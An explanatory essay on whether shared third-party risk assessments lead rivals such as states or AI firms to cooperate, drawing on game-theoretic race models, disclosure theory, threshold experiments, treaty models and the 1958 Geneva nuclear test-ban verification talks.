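# Whether shared third-party assessments of a risk lead rivals to cooperate when the rivals hold the data

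## What a shared assessment is and how it could change rivals' choices

A shared assessment is a statement of the facts about a risk, made for two or more rivals in the hope that all of them will accept it. The rivals may be states or companies, and the risk may be acid rain, a thinning ozone layer or, more recently, frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day). The assessor is usually a third party, meaning a person or body that is not one of the rivals. The assessor's independence varies a good deal, since the rivals may fund the assessment, staff it or approve its text.

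The broader concept of an assessment comes from the study of environmental politics. *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* (Clark, Mitchell and Cash, 2006) defines an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and make it public in a form that helps people make decisions. "Formal" means that an outsider can tell fairly easily who took part, who issued the result and what the result was. The definition excludes private advice to one government. A shared assessment is an assessment whose users are rivals.

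Assessing a risk is different from verification and mediation. Suppose two states sign a treaty to stop building some weapon. Inspectors who visit the factories to check that each side keeps its promise are verifying. A diplomat who carries offers between the capitals to help them bargain is mediating. An assessor studies how dangerous the weapon is and where the danger begins, and can do so before anyone has promised anything. One body sometimes does all three jobs, but it can't catch cheating with a sound assessment or use good inspections to make a government care about a danger it doesn't believe in.

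Assessors seldom start with all the evidence they need. Some of the gap is common uncertainty, which is what none of the parties know, such as where a danger threshold lies. More research can reduce it. The rest is private information, which only one party knows, and research helps there only if that party shares it. Party-held data are evidence that only one of the rivals has and can choose to release, withhold or shape, such as a company's unpublished evaluations (structured tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do).

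### A race with a shared danger

A shared assessment might lead rivals to cooperate in three ways. It could raise each side's estimate of the danger. It could make that estimate common knowledge, meaning that each side knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. It could also give both sides a single threshold to act on. An example with invented numbers shows how much each of these can affect the rivals' choices.

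Two states, A and B, each decide whether to restrain a dangerous technology or race ahead with it, and neither sees the other's choice first. A state that races alone gains 4 and costs the other 4. If both race, neither gains. If anyone races, a disaster that costs each state 100 happens with probability *q*, and a second racer makes it no likelier. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
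|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 0 | −4 − 100*q* |
| **It races** | 4 − 100*q* | −100*q* |

Apart from its effect on the risk of disaster, restraint leaves a state 4 worse off whatever its rival does, because the state either forgoes an advantage of 4 or suffers a disadvantage of 4. Restraint also avoids the disaster, a benefit worth 100*q*, but only if the rival restrains too. If *p* is the chance that the rival does, restraint is worthwhile when 100*qp* is at least 4, or *p* ≥ 0.04/*q*. At *q* = 2%, *p* would have to be 200%, so no amount of trust is enough. At *q* = 8%, a state should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same, and at *q* = 20%, the threshold falls to 20%.

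So an assessor who persuades both states that the danger is 8% rather than 2% makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even at 20%, a state that is sure its rival will race does best to race as well, so two states that both expect this will keep racing. An accurate assessment can also do harm. Suppose both states believe the danger is 8% and are restraining, and then an honest assessor shows that it is 2%. Both now race, and each has an expected loss of 2 instead of 0. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with the general observation that information can have negative value in strategic interactions.

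Common knowledge matters because it affects *p*, the probability each state assigns to the other's restraint. Suppose scientists in both states separately and secretly estimate the risk at 8%. A does not know B's estimate and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 2%, in which case B will race. A can then put the chance of B's restraint at 40% at most, which is too low for A to hold back, so A races even though the two governments agree about the danger. Publishing one figure that each state knows the other has seen removes this reason for distrust. Others remain, such as the suspicion that B is reckless or that its generals ignore such reports.

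A single threshold also helps with coordination. At any *q* above 4%, the example has two stable outcomes, everyone restraining and everyone racing, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one the states will reach. If the states have announced that they will restrain once the assessor's figure passes 5%, each has some reason to expect the other to switch at the same time. An agreed trigger is a finding that the parties have said in advance will oblige them to act. Without one, a state whose own experts estimate 6% has to guess how its rival will interpret the rival's own estimate of 4.5%. Whether people who know where a threshold lies actually coordinate on it is a question for experiments and treaty models.

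*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, gives a fuller model in which two states either race towards superintelligence or pause. In one region of the results, named "Trust", both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears pausing alone, as in the invented example at 8%. In another region, the loss from catastrophe is so great that it is rational for each state to pause whatever the other does. The invented example has no such region because one racer is as dangerous as two in it.

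In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while a safety threshold advances at its own steady rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that threshold. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone). At moderate risk, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide their internal progress, because a firm that stops pacing can then build a longer lead before its rival responds.

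Both models assume that the rivals already agree on the risk, which is what a shared assessment is supposed to achieve. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same 15% chance of catastrophe from racing, a figure they derive from expert surveys. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh face a single risk function that both know. Neither model covers what rivals do when they disagree about the danger, or when one has seen evidence that the other has not.

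### When one rival holds the data

Suppose now that A, using private data, estimates *q* at 2%, while B and the assessor, who have not seen the data, estimate it at 8%. A races, because by holding back it would still give up 4 and would now gain at most 2. However prominently the assessor publishes the 8% figure, A's choice will not change, because A has better evidence, or thinks it has.

B also trusts A less if B merely suspects that A has reassuring data of this sort. If B thinks this is 60% likely, B can put the chance of A's restraint at no more than 40%. B requires 50%, so B races. This holds whether or not B expects A's data to be right. B's restraint can prevent the disaster only if A also shows restraint, so the size of the danger when A races doesn't affect B's choice.

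A would not willingly show B reassuring data. If A races, it earns 2 on average when B restrains and loses 2 when B races, so it would like B to stay frightened. A would be glad to share alarming data. If the files put *q* at 20%, showing them to B lowers the trust that B needs from 50% to 20%.

An argument from economics implies that B can learn a good deal even from A's silence. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman holds several pieces of data about his product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer knows this and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything.

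An example with numbers (again invented) shows why. Sellers have goods of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, in equal shares, and buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If every seller keeps quiet, buyers pay 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 can get more by proving their quality, so they do. The goods of the sellers who keep quiet now average 2, so sellers with a 3 prove their quality too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 do the same. Only sellers with a 1 still keep quiet, so buyers take silence to mean a 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

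A would like to hide from B the "unfavourable" fact that the danger is small. B therefore infers from A's silence that A has probably seen reassuring data and is going to race. That inference is correct, or nearly so, and B races too. Unravelling gives B information, but whether this leads to restraint depends on what B learns.

The argument needs three conditions. First, the others must know that the data exist. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, unravelling fails once the receiver is unsure whether the sender knows anything. If a rival may never have run the test, it can stay silent without giving itself away. Second, the holder must be capable of verifiable disclosure, meaning that the receiver can check whether the released data are true. Milgrom's salesman meets this condition because he cannot lie, as when he demonstrates a product. Third, disclosure must cost the holder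 little. If proving quality cost 1.75 in the example above, only sellers with a 5 would pay. The rest would stay silent, with an average quality of 2.5, and buyers could no longer tell a 4 from a 1.

Even when the conditions hold, receivers may not be suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game and found that senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were too trusting about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback on their guesses.

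For rivals, the condition on cost is probably the one that fails most often, because the evidence about a danger tends to be in the same files as the technology's secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* lists the exposure of sensitive information about strategic technology as a risk of cooperation. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share (2025)*, on government institutes that test AI systems, adds that each further recipient makes a leak more likely, and that a leak could help a competing state catch up. It also warns that companies that fear careless handling may withhold information from their own government's institute unless the law compels them to share it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race (2026)* argues that racing is itself likely to promote secrecy.

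Unlike the salesman, a company with a rival also has more than one audience. Disclosing data that would frighten its competitor into holding back might also bring a ban from its own government. If the company stays silent, its competitor cannot tell whether the data are reassuring and the company plans to race, or the data are alarming and it fears the regulator.

One compromise is aggregate reporting, which releases totals or summaries but keeps each party's detailed data hidden. This reduces the harm disclosure can do to the data holder, but it also makes the disclosure less credible, because a total is hard to check without the detail behind it.

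### What the users have to think of it

An assessor might obtain every file and still have no effect. The Harvard Global Environmental Assessment project studied why some assessments influenced governments and others did not. Its researchers at first expected the answer to lie in the content of the reports and in how assessors made them credible, but they changed their minds partway through. Clark and colleagues write that the report was the wrong thing to look at in almost every case, and that influence seemed to come from the long process of collecting, arguing and explaining around it.

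Credibility was also only one of three judgements that mattered. Users find an assessment salient when they believe it bears on a decision they have to make, credible when they trust its data, methods and inferences, and legitimate when they believe the process was fair and took account of their concerns. Because users make these judgements, one government can find an assessment credible while another finds it suspect. In one of the project's cases, some farmers in Zimbabwe planted according to rainfall forecasts based on El Niño, while others did not.

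*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, by Cash, Clark and colleagues, stresses that information has to be salient, credible and legitimate to several audiences at once, and that there are trade-offs among these qualities. An assessment shared by rivals therefore has to meet all three standards for each side. A panel of the most eminent scientists may be credible everywhere and still look illegitimate to a state that has no one on it. Adding each government's nominees makes the panel more legitimate but may reduce its credibility. The problem is worse when the rivals hold the data, because an assessor who accepts one side's figures without checking them gives the other side a reason to doubt the result.

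The Harvard researchers describe their scheme as a set of propositions drawn from cases, which they left others to test. They also suspected that meeting all three criteria is necessary for influence but not sufficient, since a government can find an assessment relevant, sound and fair and still do nothing.

### Experts and interests

The political scientist Peter Haas makes the most developed case that experts can bring states together. His *Introduction* (Haas 1992), which opens a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, describes what he calls epistemic communities. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share certain values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for weighing evidence, and a policy enterprise.

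Haas argues that officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem do not know what their country's interest in it is, so they turn to specialists. The specialists' account of causes and effects then shapes what the officials want. Some of the specialists gain lasting influence inside ministries and international secretariats. When members of one network advise several governments, or a government they have persuaded lobbies the others, national interests converge and a common policy becomes more likely.

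Haas says these experts explain physical and social processes and the likely consequences of acting on them, but don't guess at other states' intentions. In the invented example, they inform *q* and have little effect on *p*, except that each government may trust the other a little more because it knows they both hear the same advice.

Many scholars of international relations doubt that shared assessments do much to change rivals' choices. In Clark and colleagues' summary of the sceptics' view, governments assume that other governments produce information to gain an advantage, so they discount it. The sceptics also hold that when security or wealth is at stake, scientific findings have little effect of their own and states act when it suits them.

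Changing the example shows what the sceptics have in mind. Suppose the disaster would still cost A 100 but would cost B only 20, and both accept, as common knowledge, that *q* is 8%. Restraint is now worth at most 1.6 to B and still costs it 4, so B races even though an assessor has no mistaken belief to correct. A could pay B to hold back, and any payment between 2.4 and 4 would leave neither state wanting to race alone, but A will want to pay 2.4 and B will want to receive 4. This is a distributional conflict, a disagreement about who should bear the cost of acting rather than about whether the danger is real. Certainty about the facts does not resolve this kind of conflict and may make it worse.

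Haas concedes that how far states follow the experts still depends strongly on the distribution of power among those states. John Ikenberry's study in Haas's own special issue, on the economic settlement that Britain and the United States reached after the Second World War, suggests that experts could agree only on matters far from the main political disputes. However, *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) credits an American community of experts with a key role in spreading the idea of nuclear arms control, a subject central to national security. Adler adds that this community was a collection of factions with some common ground.

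Evidence that could distinguish the two accounts is scarce. The contributors to Haas's volume compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where it was not, and compared policymakers' beliefs over time. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) finds that most later work focused narrowly on groups of scientists and examined single cases. A single case in which experts agreed and governments then acted fits Haas's account, but it fits the sceptics' account equally well if the governments had their own reasons to act.

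## Experiments and treaty models on whether knowing the danger helps

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found in experiments that groups of students who know where a danger begins usually act together to avoid it. Economists who model treaties as games have found that better knowledge can make agreement harder, but they studied a different kind of knowledge. The students learned about a danger that threatened all of them equally, while the countries in the models learned which of them would gain from a treaty.

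### Ten players and a threshold

For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could give up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. Ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member of the group, including the giver. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost around €15. The instructions did not mention the climate.

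Each player first proposed a total contribution for the group and pledged an amount of their own. The whole group saw these figures, which were not binding. The players then chose their actual contributions simultaneously and anonymously. They played five practice rounds with changing partners, then one round for money.

In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. A second version kept the same threshold but made the loss a random amount between €10 and €20. In a third, the loss was €15 and the threshold was random, from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. A fourth used both the random loss and the random threshold. A computerised spinning wheel set the random values after everyone had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, added 300 students and three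 versions in which the threshold lay in a narrower range around 150. Ten groups played each version.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups sure to avoid the loss, out of 10 | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 151 | 98% |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 | 156 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €15 | 4 | 154 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €15 | 0 | 117 | 55% |
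| 135–165 | €15 | 0 | 113 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 | 77 | 18% |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 | 80 | 25% |

When players knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the most successful of the 20 groups still faced an 80% chance of disaster. In the version with a fixed loss, players proposed an average total of 166 chips, pledged 158 between them and gave 77.

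Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference, because even the smallest possible loss was worth preventing, so players didn't need to know the exact amount. A fair share of 15 chips costs a player €6 and returns €0.75, for a net cost of €5.25. If the other nine players give their shares, a player who gives nothing saves €5.25 but causes a loss of at least €10.

Uncertainty about the threshold changes this calculation. If the range is 100 to 200 and the group's total is already inside it, one more €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the giver, who also gets €0.05 back, so the giver spends €1 to gain €0.20. The ten players together gain €2 from the same chip, so the group would do best to give all 200, but no single player has a selfish reason to buy the expensive chips. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

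If the range is only ten chips wide, the same €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, more than the chip costs. The break-even width is 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the chip's net price of €0.95. In theory, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 should not save a group, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 should make success possible. The groups behaved much as predicted. With a range of 140 to 160, contributions were about 50% higher than with the widest range, but no group reached even 140. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups gave enough to be safe, and the other six each had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping disaster.

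An assessor could therefore make a threshold estimate far more precise without affecting the outcome, and a small further improvement could then matter a great deal. The break-even width also depends on the size of the loss. By the same formula, a range of nearly 32 chips would be narrow enough if the loss were €30. So evidence that a disaster would be worse on average might help, even though a more precise estimate of the same average doesn't. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test this, because they kept the average loss at €15 in every version.

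### Repeated play and costly thresholds

Rivals usually have more than one chance to act and can watch each other in between. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell had 240 people at an Australian university play a similar game over ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40, could contribute up to $4 a round, and lost 90% of what they had left if the group's total fell short of a threshold. When players knew the threshold was $120, 90% of groups avoided the loss. When it could be anywhere between $0 and $240, the average chance of avoiding the loss was 42%.

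Part of the difference between that 42% and the near-zero rate in Magdeburg comes from the ranges of possible thresholds. A group that gave $101 would have escaped 42% of the time, because the threshold might have been very low. The students in Magdeburg got no protection from their first 100 chips.

Other groups started with the same wide range and learned halfway through that it had narrowed. Their chance of escape was 38% when the range narrowed to $84–156 and 61% when it narrowed to $108–132. Players given the more precise warning contributed significantly more in the remaining rounds than players who got no warning. The chance of escape without a warning was 42%, but with only ten groups per version, the difference from 61% could be due to luck. Only two of the ten groups given the more precise warning reached the $132 that would have made them safe, although it would have cost each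 player less than $2 more on average.

Players in all these games at least knew the odds. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* also found that every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and that uncertainty did the most damage when players did not know how likely each possible value was. An assessor who can give a range for the threshold but no probabilities therefore leaves rivals worse off than the spinning wheel left the players.

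Groups may also miss a known threshold if reaching it requires a large enough contribution. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each person 40 tokens. When the threshold was 100 tokens, half of what the group owned, all 25 groups reached it. When it was 150 tokens, only 64% did, even though everyone knew the figure. Of the groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 tokens, 28% gave 150.

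In the same experiment, some groups first heard that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it was close to 150. Contributions rose sharply, but only 28% of groups reached 150 after a moderately precise warning and 36% after a very precise one. The late warning probably explains much of the failure. A group on course for 100 tokens had given about 50 by halfway and could give at most 100 more, so it could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

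### When players hold private signals

The experimenter in these games told every player the same thing. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, instead let players obtain private signals about an uncertain threshold, which raised the rate at which they met it by 12 percentage points. The rate rose by another 11 points when players could also see whether their partner had obtained a signal, mainly because of pairs in which both had. The second increase fits the idea that a shared assessment works partly by creating common knowledge.

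It is easier to see that a rival is informed than to find out what the rival knows. In *Common-Value Public Goods and Informational Social Dilemmas*, Cox and Stoddard gave three players private signals about whether contributions to a joint project would pay a high or a low return, and let them send each other free messages. Everyone gains if the messages are true, but each player can gain more by exaggerating the return so that the others contribute. *Group size and common value public goods* shows in theory that if all players reason this way, they all report a high value and nobody learns anything from the messages. In the experiment, however, players were mostly truthful, and their messages influenced contributions. When Cox and Stoddard increased the reward for exaggeration, players became less truthful and the messages helped less.

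Rivals with a great deal at stake presumably behave more as the theory predicts than these players did, so a state's alarming claims may do little to persuade others unless it discloses evidence they can verify.

### When learning makes agreement harder

The players in the threshold games all stood to lose the same amount. Countries often stand to lose different amounts, and an invented example shows how this can affect an agreement. Two countries can carry out a joint project only if each pays 3. One will gain 8 and the other nothing, but neither knows which it will be. Each expects to gain 4 on average, for a profit of 1, so both sign.

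Now suppose that, before the countries sign, scientists find out which one will gain. The winner would make a profit of 5 and the loser would lose 3, so the loser refuses and the countries forgo a joint profit of 2. The winner can still get the loser to sign by paying it between 3 and 5. If it pays 4, each country ends up with a profit of 1, the same as it expected before the finding. Without a payment, an accurate finding that both countries believe prevents an agreement that both would otherwise have signed.

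Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, made this argument formally. In their model, three countries that benefit by different amounts from a cut in pollution each decide whether to join a treaty. Members then choose the cuts that are best for the group, and each outsider chooses the cut that is best for itself. A treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. All three countries stay in when they do not yet know who will benefit most. Once they know, at most two stay in, and the countries are worse off on average. Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information may leave society worse off, and that countries should negotiate early, while their prospects still look alike.

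This ignorance is called the "veil of uncertainty", a term Finus and Pintassilgo credit to Brennan and Buchanan. Their paper, *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, has the same title as the paper it extends. They report that Kolstad's *Systematic uncertainty in self-enforcing international environmental agreements* (2007) confirmed Na and Shin's conclusion with a slightly different model, and then examine how far that conclusion depends on what the countries learn.

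Their model allows any number of countries. When the countries know the total benefit of cutting pollution but not how it will be divided, three of them sign the treaty. If they learn the division before deciding whether to sign, only the two with the most to gain sign, or none if there are just three countries. Countries outside the treaty that know their own benefits also cut pollution by very different amounts. Because each further cut costs more than the last, this makes the same total reduction more expensive than if they had all cut equally.

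The result changes when countries don't know the size of a benefit they all share equally. Learning it then leaves membership at three and makes the countries better off, because they cut a lot when cutting is worthwhile and little when it isn't. Learning also helps in the two-country example if there is an even chance that both countries will gain 8 or that neither will gain anything. Countries that sign without knowing which still make 1 each on average. Countries that find out first go ahead with the project only when it is worthwhile, so each makes 5 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 2.5.

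Learning which countries will face high costs reduces treaty membership from three countries to two, but it also lets countries cut emissions where doing so is cheap. Finus and Pintassilgo find that this saving outweighs the loss of a member when there are eight or more countries.

Payments between treaty members can reverse the harm from learning who benefits. With up to eight countries, payments keep the treaty at three members. With nine or more, countries that know who benefits form a larger treaty than countries that don't. The more members differ, the more they can gain by redistributing the cuts among themselves, and payments let every member share that gain.

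Timing can also help. Three countries still sign if they join before learning who benefits and choose their cuts afterwards. An agreed trigger has a similar structure, since the parties commit before the finding arrives. But in the model a member cannot withdraw after learning that it loses, while real governments can often find a way to do so.

These models show how knowledge could hurt cooperation, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. Even when countries negotiate before learning, only three sign, however many there are, so in a world of twenty countries ignorance adds only one member. Fujita also extended Na and Shin's model to more countries, in *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, and found that negotiating before or after learning made no significant difference. He attributes the difference between his result and theirs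 to a different assumption in his model.

### Applying the results to rivals

On this evidence, a shared assessment should help most when it locates, within a narrow range, a threshold that is dangerous for everyone. It should also help if it shows that the common loss would be larger than the rivals had thought. A more precise estimate of the damage should matter little if even the low estimate justifies acting. Findings about who will suffer or who will have to pay are likely to hurt cooperation unless the winners can compensate the losers. An assessor can't always supply the helpful findings without these, because a study that measures the total harm from a pollutant may also have to show where it lands.

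The threshold experiments used small stakes, and most participants were students. The online participants were aged 18 to 79, and uncertainty also reduced their success when the threshold was high, so the effect doesn't seem limited to students. But their bonuses could not exceed £20, and nobody was acting for a government or a company.

The source of the information is a bigger problem. The experimenter announced the threshold or its range to everyone at once, and no player had a reason to doubt it. A third party assessing a real danger can't count on that trust. Its figure may also be too vague to prompt action. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024) argues that climate tipping points are too uncertain and seem too abstract to do so. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that states should build incentives such as trade restrictions into their treaties,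 because fear of an uncertain threshold would not be enough.

Defection also brought no advantage over the other players. Someone who held back in Magdeburg kept their own money but took none from the others, whereas a state that races alone in the race-or-restrain example gains at its rival's expense. If a player who gave nothing could also take €10 from the others, holding back would be worth €15.25 and the disaster would cost €15, so even a perfectly known threshold would not stop a selfish player from defecting.

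The treaty models also leave out hidden data, since all the countries in them learn the same things at the same time. Suppose that in the two-country example, only country A can secretly find out who will gain 8. If A discovers that it is the loser, it refuses to sign. If A is willing to sign and B is sure that A has looked, B can infer that B is the loser, so B refuses.

B may refuse to sign even when it is not sure that A has looked. Suppose B thinks there is a 40% chance that A has. In 60 cases out of 100, A is ignorant and signs. In the other 40, A knows the answer and signs only in the 20 where it wins. B therefore gains in 30 of the 80 cases in which A signs. A 30 in 80 chance of gaining 8 is worth 3, which is exactly what B gives up by signing. If B thinks the chance that A has looked is higher than 40%, it refuses, even if A has never looked.

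The countries could avoid this by agreeing in advance that whichever of them gains will pay 4 to the other. Each would then make a profit of 1 whatever happened, and A's secret would no longer matter to B. This works only if both can see afterwards who gained. If the only evidence is in A's files, B has to rely on what A reports.

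## Detecting nuclear tests, 1958 to 1996

In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to assess whether a ban on nuclear tests could be verified. Underground tests were the hard part, and the scientists reached agreement even though nearly all the evidence about such tests came from one American explosion. Less than five months later, data from new American tests undercut their findings. Governments did not conclude a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

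In their work on verification, the scientists had to assess how large a secret explosion a monitoring network might miss, so that governments could judge the risk of signing a test ban.

### The Conference of Experts

The campaign for a test ban grew out of fear of fallout. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. By 1957 both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but the United States wanted a working control system before any commitment to stop testing, because it feared that the Soviet Union, a closed society, could test in secret. The Soviet Union wanted the commitment first, because it suspected that inspectors would be spies.

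President Eisenhower proposed that experts meet to settle the technical questions, writing in April 1958 that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) explains that the Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow and that the meeting was a formality, whereas the Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. In Geneva, the Soviet delegation spent the first two days trying to make the West promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, which would have been an agreed trigger. The Western delegation refused, and the conference went ahead without the promise.

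The meeting also had no third party. The United Nations provided the building but did not sponsor the meeting, and the rivals' own scientists wrote the report. The United States, Britain, France and Canada formed a single Western team, while the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent delegations for the other side. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the US government balanced its delegation politically, with one opponent of a ban, one moderate supporter and a "neutral" chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet side, which also included a senior diplomat.

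The West had plenty of data on explosions in the air. When Soviet experts claimed that sound waves from a test would carry a very long way, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests overnight and showed that the range was much shorter. The Soviet delegation accepted their draft with minor changes.

For underground explosions, the experts had data from Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test that the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, at first announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected the test. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 km.

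Debris from a deep test stays underground, so only seismic waves can reveal the test from a distance. Earthquakes also produce seismic waves, and about ten a day are as strong as the Rainier test. The experts had one accepted way of telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. To use this method, the experts wanted a clear first movement at five or more stations.

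The West would not accept readings from stations run by the country under suspicion. Switching a few wires in a seismograph turns an upward movement on the record into a downward one, which could make a bomb look like an earthquake. The network therefore needed foreign staff on Soviet soil, so Moscow cared a great deal about its size. Western scientists calculated that identifying 90% of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations worldwide, while the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110.

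The British physicist William Penney found the compromise, a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. It would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The other 10% would remain suspicious, and inspectors would have to visit the sites. The Soviets estimated that there would be 20 such events a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Both sides recommended the network, but they did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every unexplained event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

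Many Americans arrived at the meeting suspecting that the Soviet Union wanted a detection system with gaps so that it could test in secret. Herbert Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for American intelligence officers, reports that all the Western delegates he discussed this with changed their minds. Soviet experts had pressed for a network that could detect one-kiloton explosions, which a government planning to cheat would be unlikely to want. They had also made concessions on secrecy, agreeing to sampling flights with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 control posts on Soviet territory and the principle of inspection.

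Although Haas does not expect experts to judge rivals' intentions, the experts in Geneva learned something about the other side's intentions, mostly by watching how it bargained. But only the people in the room saw this. Edward Teller, the American physicist who most prominently opposed a ban, was not persuaded, and he and other critics called the conference a Soviet propaganda victory.

The day after the experts' conference ended, Eisenhower proposed that formal negotiations begin on 31 October and offered to stop testing for a year. The experts' report was probably the immediate reason, since Richards and Zavales write that the US government felt compelled to show its commitment. The Soviet Union needed less persuading because it had announced in March that it would stop testing if the others did. All three nuclear powers then carried out large series of tests before the talks began.

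### New data from one side

The American series that October, Hardtack II, included several underground explosions. Their seismic waves were about 60% as large as scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first movement of the ground was harder to make out.

Seismologists measure the size of earthquakes and explosions by magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which one extra unit means waves ten times larger. Earthquakes are roughly ten times more common with each unit down the scale. If an explosion of a given yield has a magnitude half a unit lower than expected, about three times as many earthquakes resemble it. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year could pass for a five-kiloton explosion, compared with the Geneva experts' earlier estimate of 20 to 100.

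The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records how American officials decided on 30 December 1958 to handle a new seismic finding. A working group of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva report's claim about five-kiloton explosions applied "more nearly to about 20 KT", though it admitted that its data were inadequate. Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, warned that publishing the results before showing them to the Soviet delegation would cast doubt on American motives. The officials agreed to brief the Soviet side privately and make an announcement the next day. Their chief negotiator expected the Soviet delegation to be suspicious at first but thought it would probably accept the data as accurate.

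The Soviet Union did not trust the new American data, and it had reasons for distrust beyond the timing. At that same meeting, the Atomic Energy Commission used the data to argue that the United States should ban only atmospheric tests for now. The commission built the weapons, and it had already published a misleading figure for the Rainier test. The Soviet Union couldn't check the results with a test of its own, because it held its first underground nuclear test in October 1961. It also couldn't tell whether Washington would have been as quick to share data that made detection look easy. As the disclosure argument implies, a government that wanted strict controls would gladly publish evidence that they were necessary.

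For months Soviet diplomats refused to consider the data, saying that the Americans had not used the seismographs specified in 1958. Meanwhile an American panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner looked for ways to improve the network. Its recommendations included putting 100 seismographs at each post instead of ten. The State Department's secret *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, from September 1959, estimated that the improved network would identify 260 of the 290 Soviet earthquakes a year stronger than a five-kiloton explosion, or 90%, the rate the Geneva experts had promised. So even by American figures, better equipment could have made up for most of the drop in the network's estimated capability after Hardtack, if a tester did nothing to weaken the signal.

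### The big hole

Albert Latter and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had by then worked out how a tester might disguise the size of a nuclear explosion. An ordinary underground explosion crushes the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a very large cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to flex and spring back undamaged. Latter calculated that this could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb, twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, could look like a one-kiloton bomb.

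Nobody had tried setting off a nuclear device in a giant cavern. Berkner's panel thought that a factor of ten was more realistic. The joint American and British group wrote that engineers were very unlikely to settle the matter in under a year and might not settle it in several. All the governments shared this uncertainty, since none had secret data on nuclear explosions in giant caverns.

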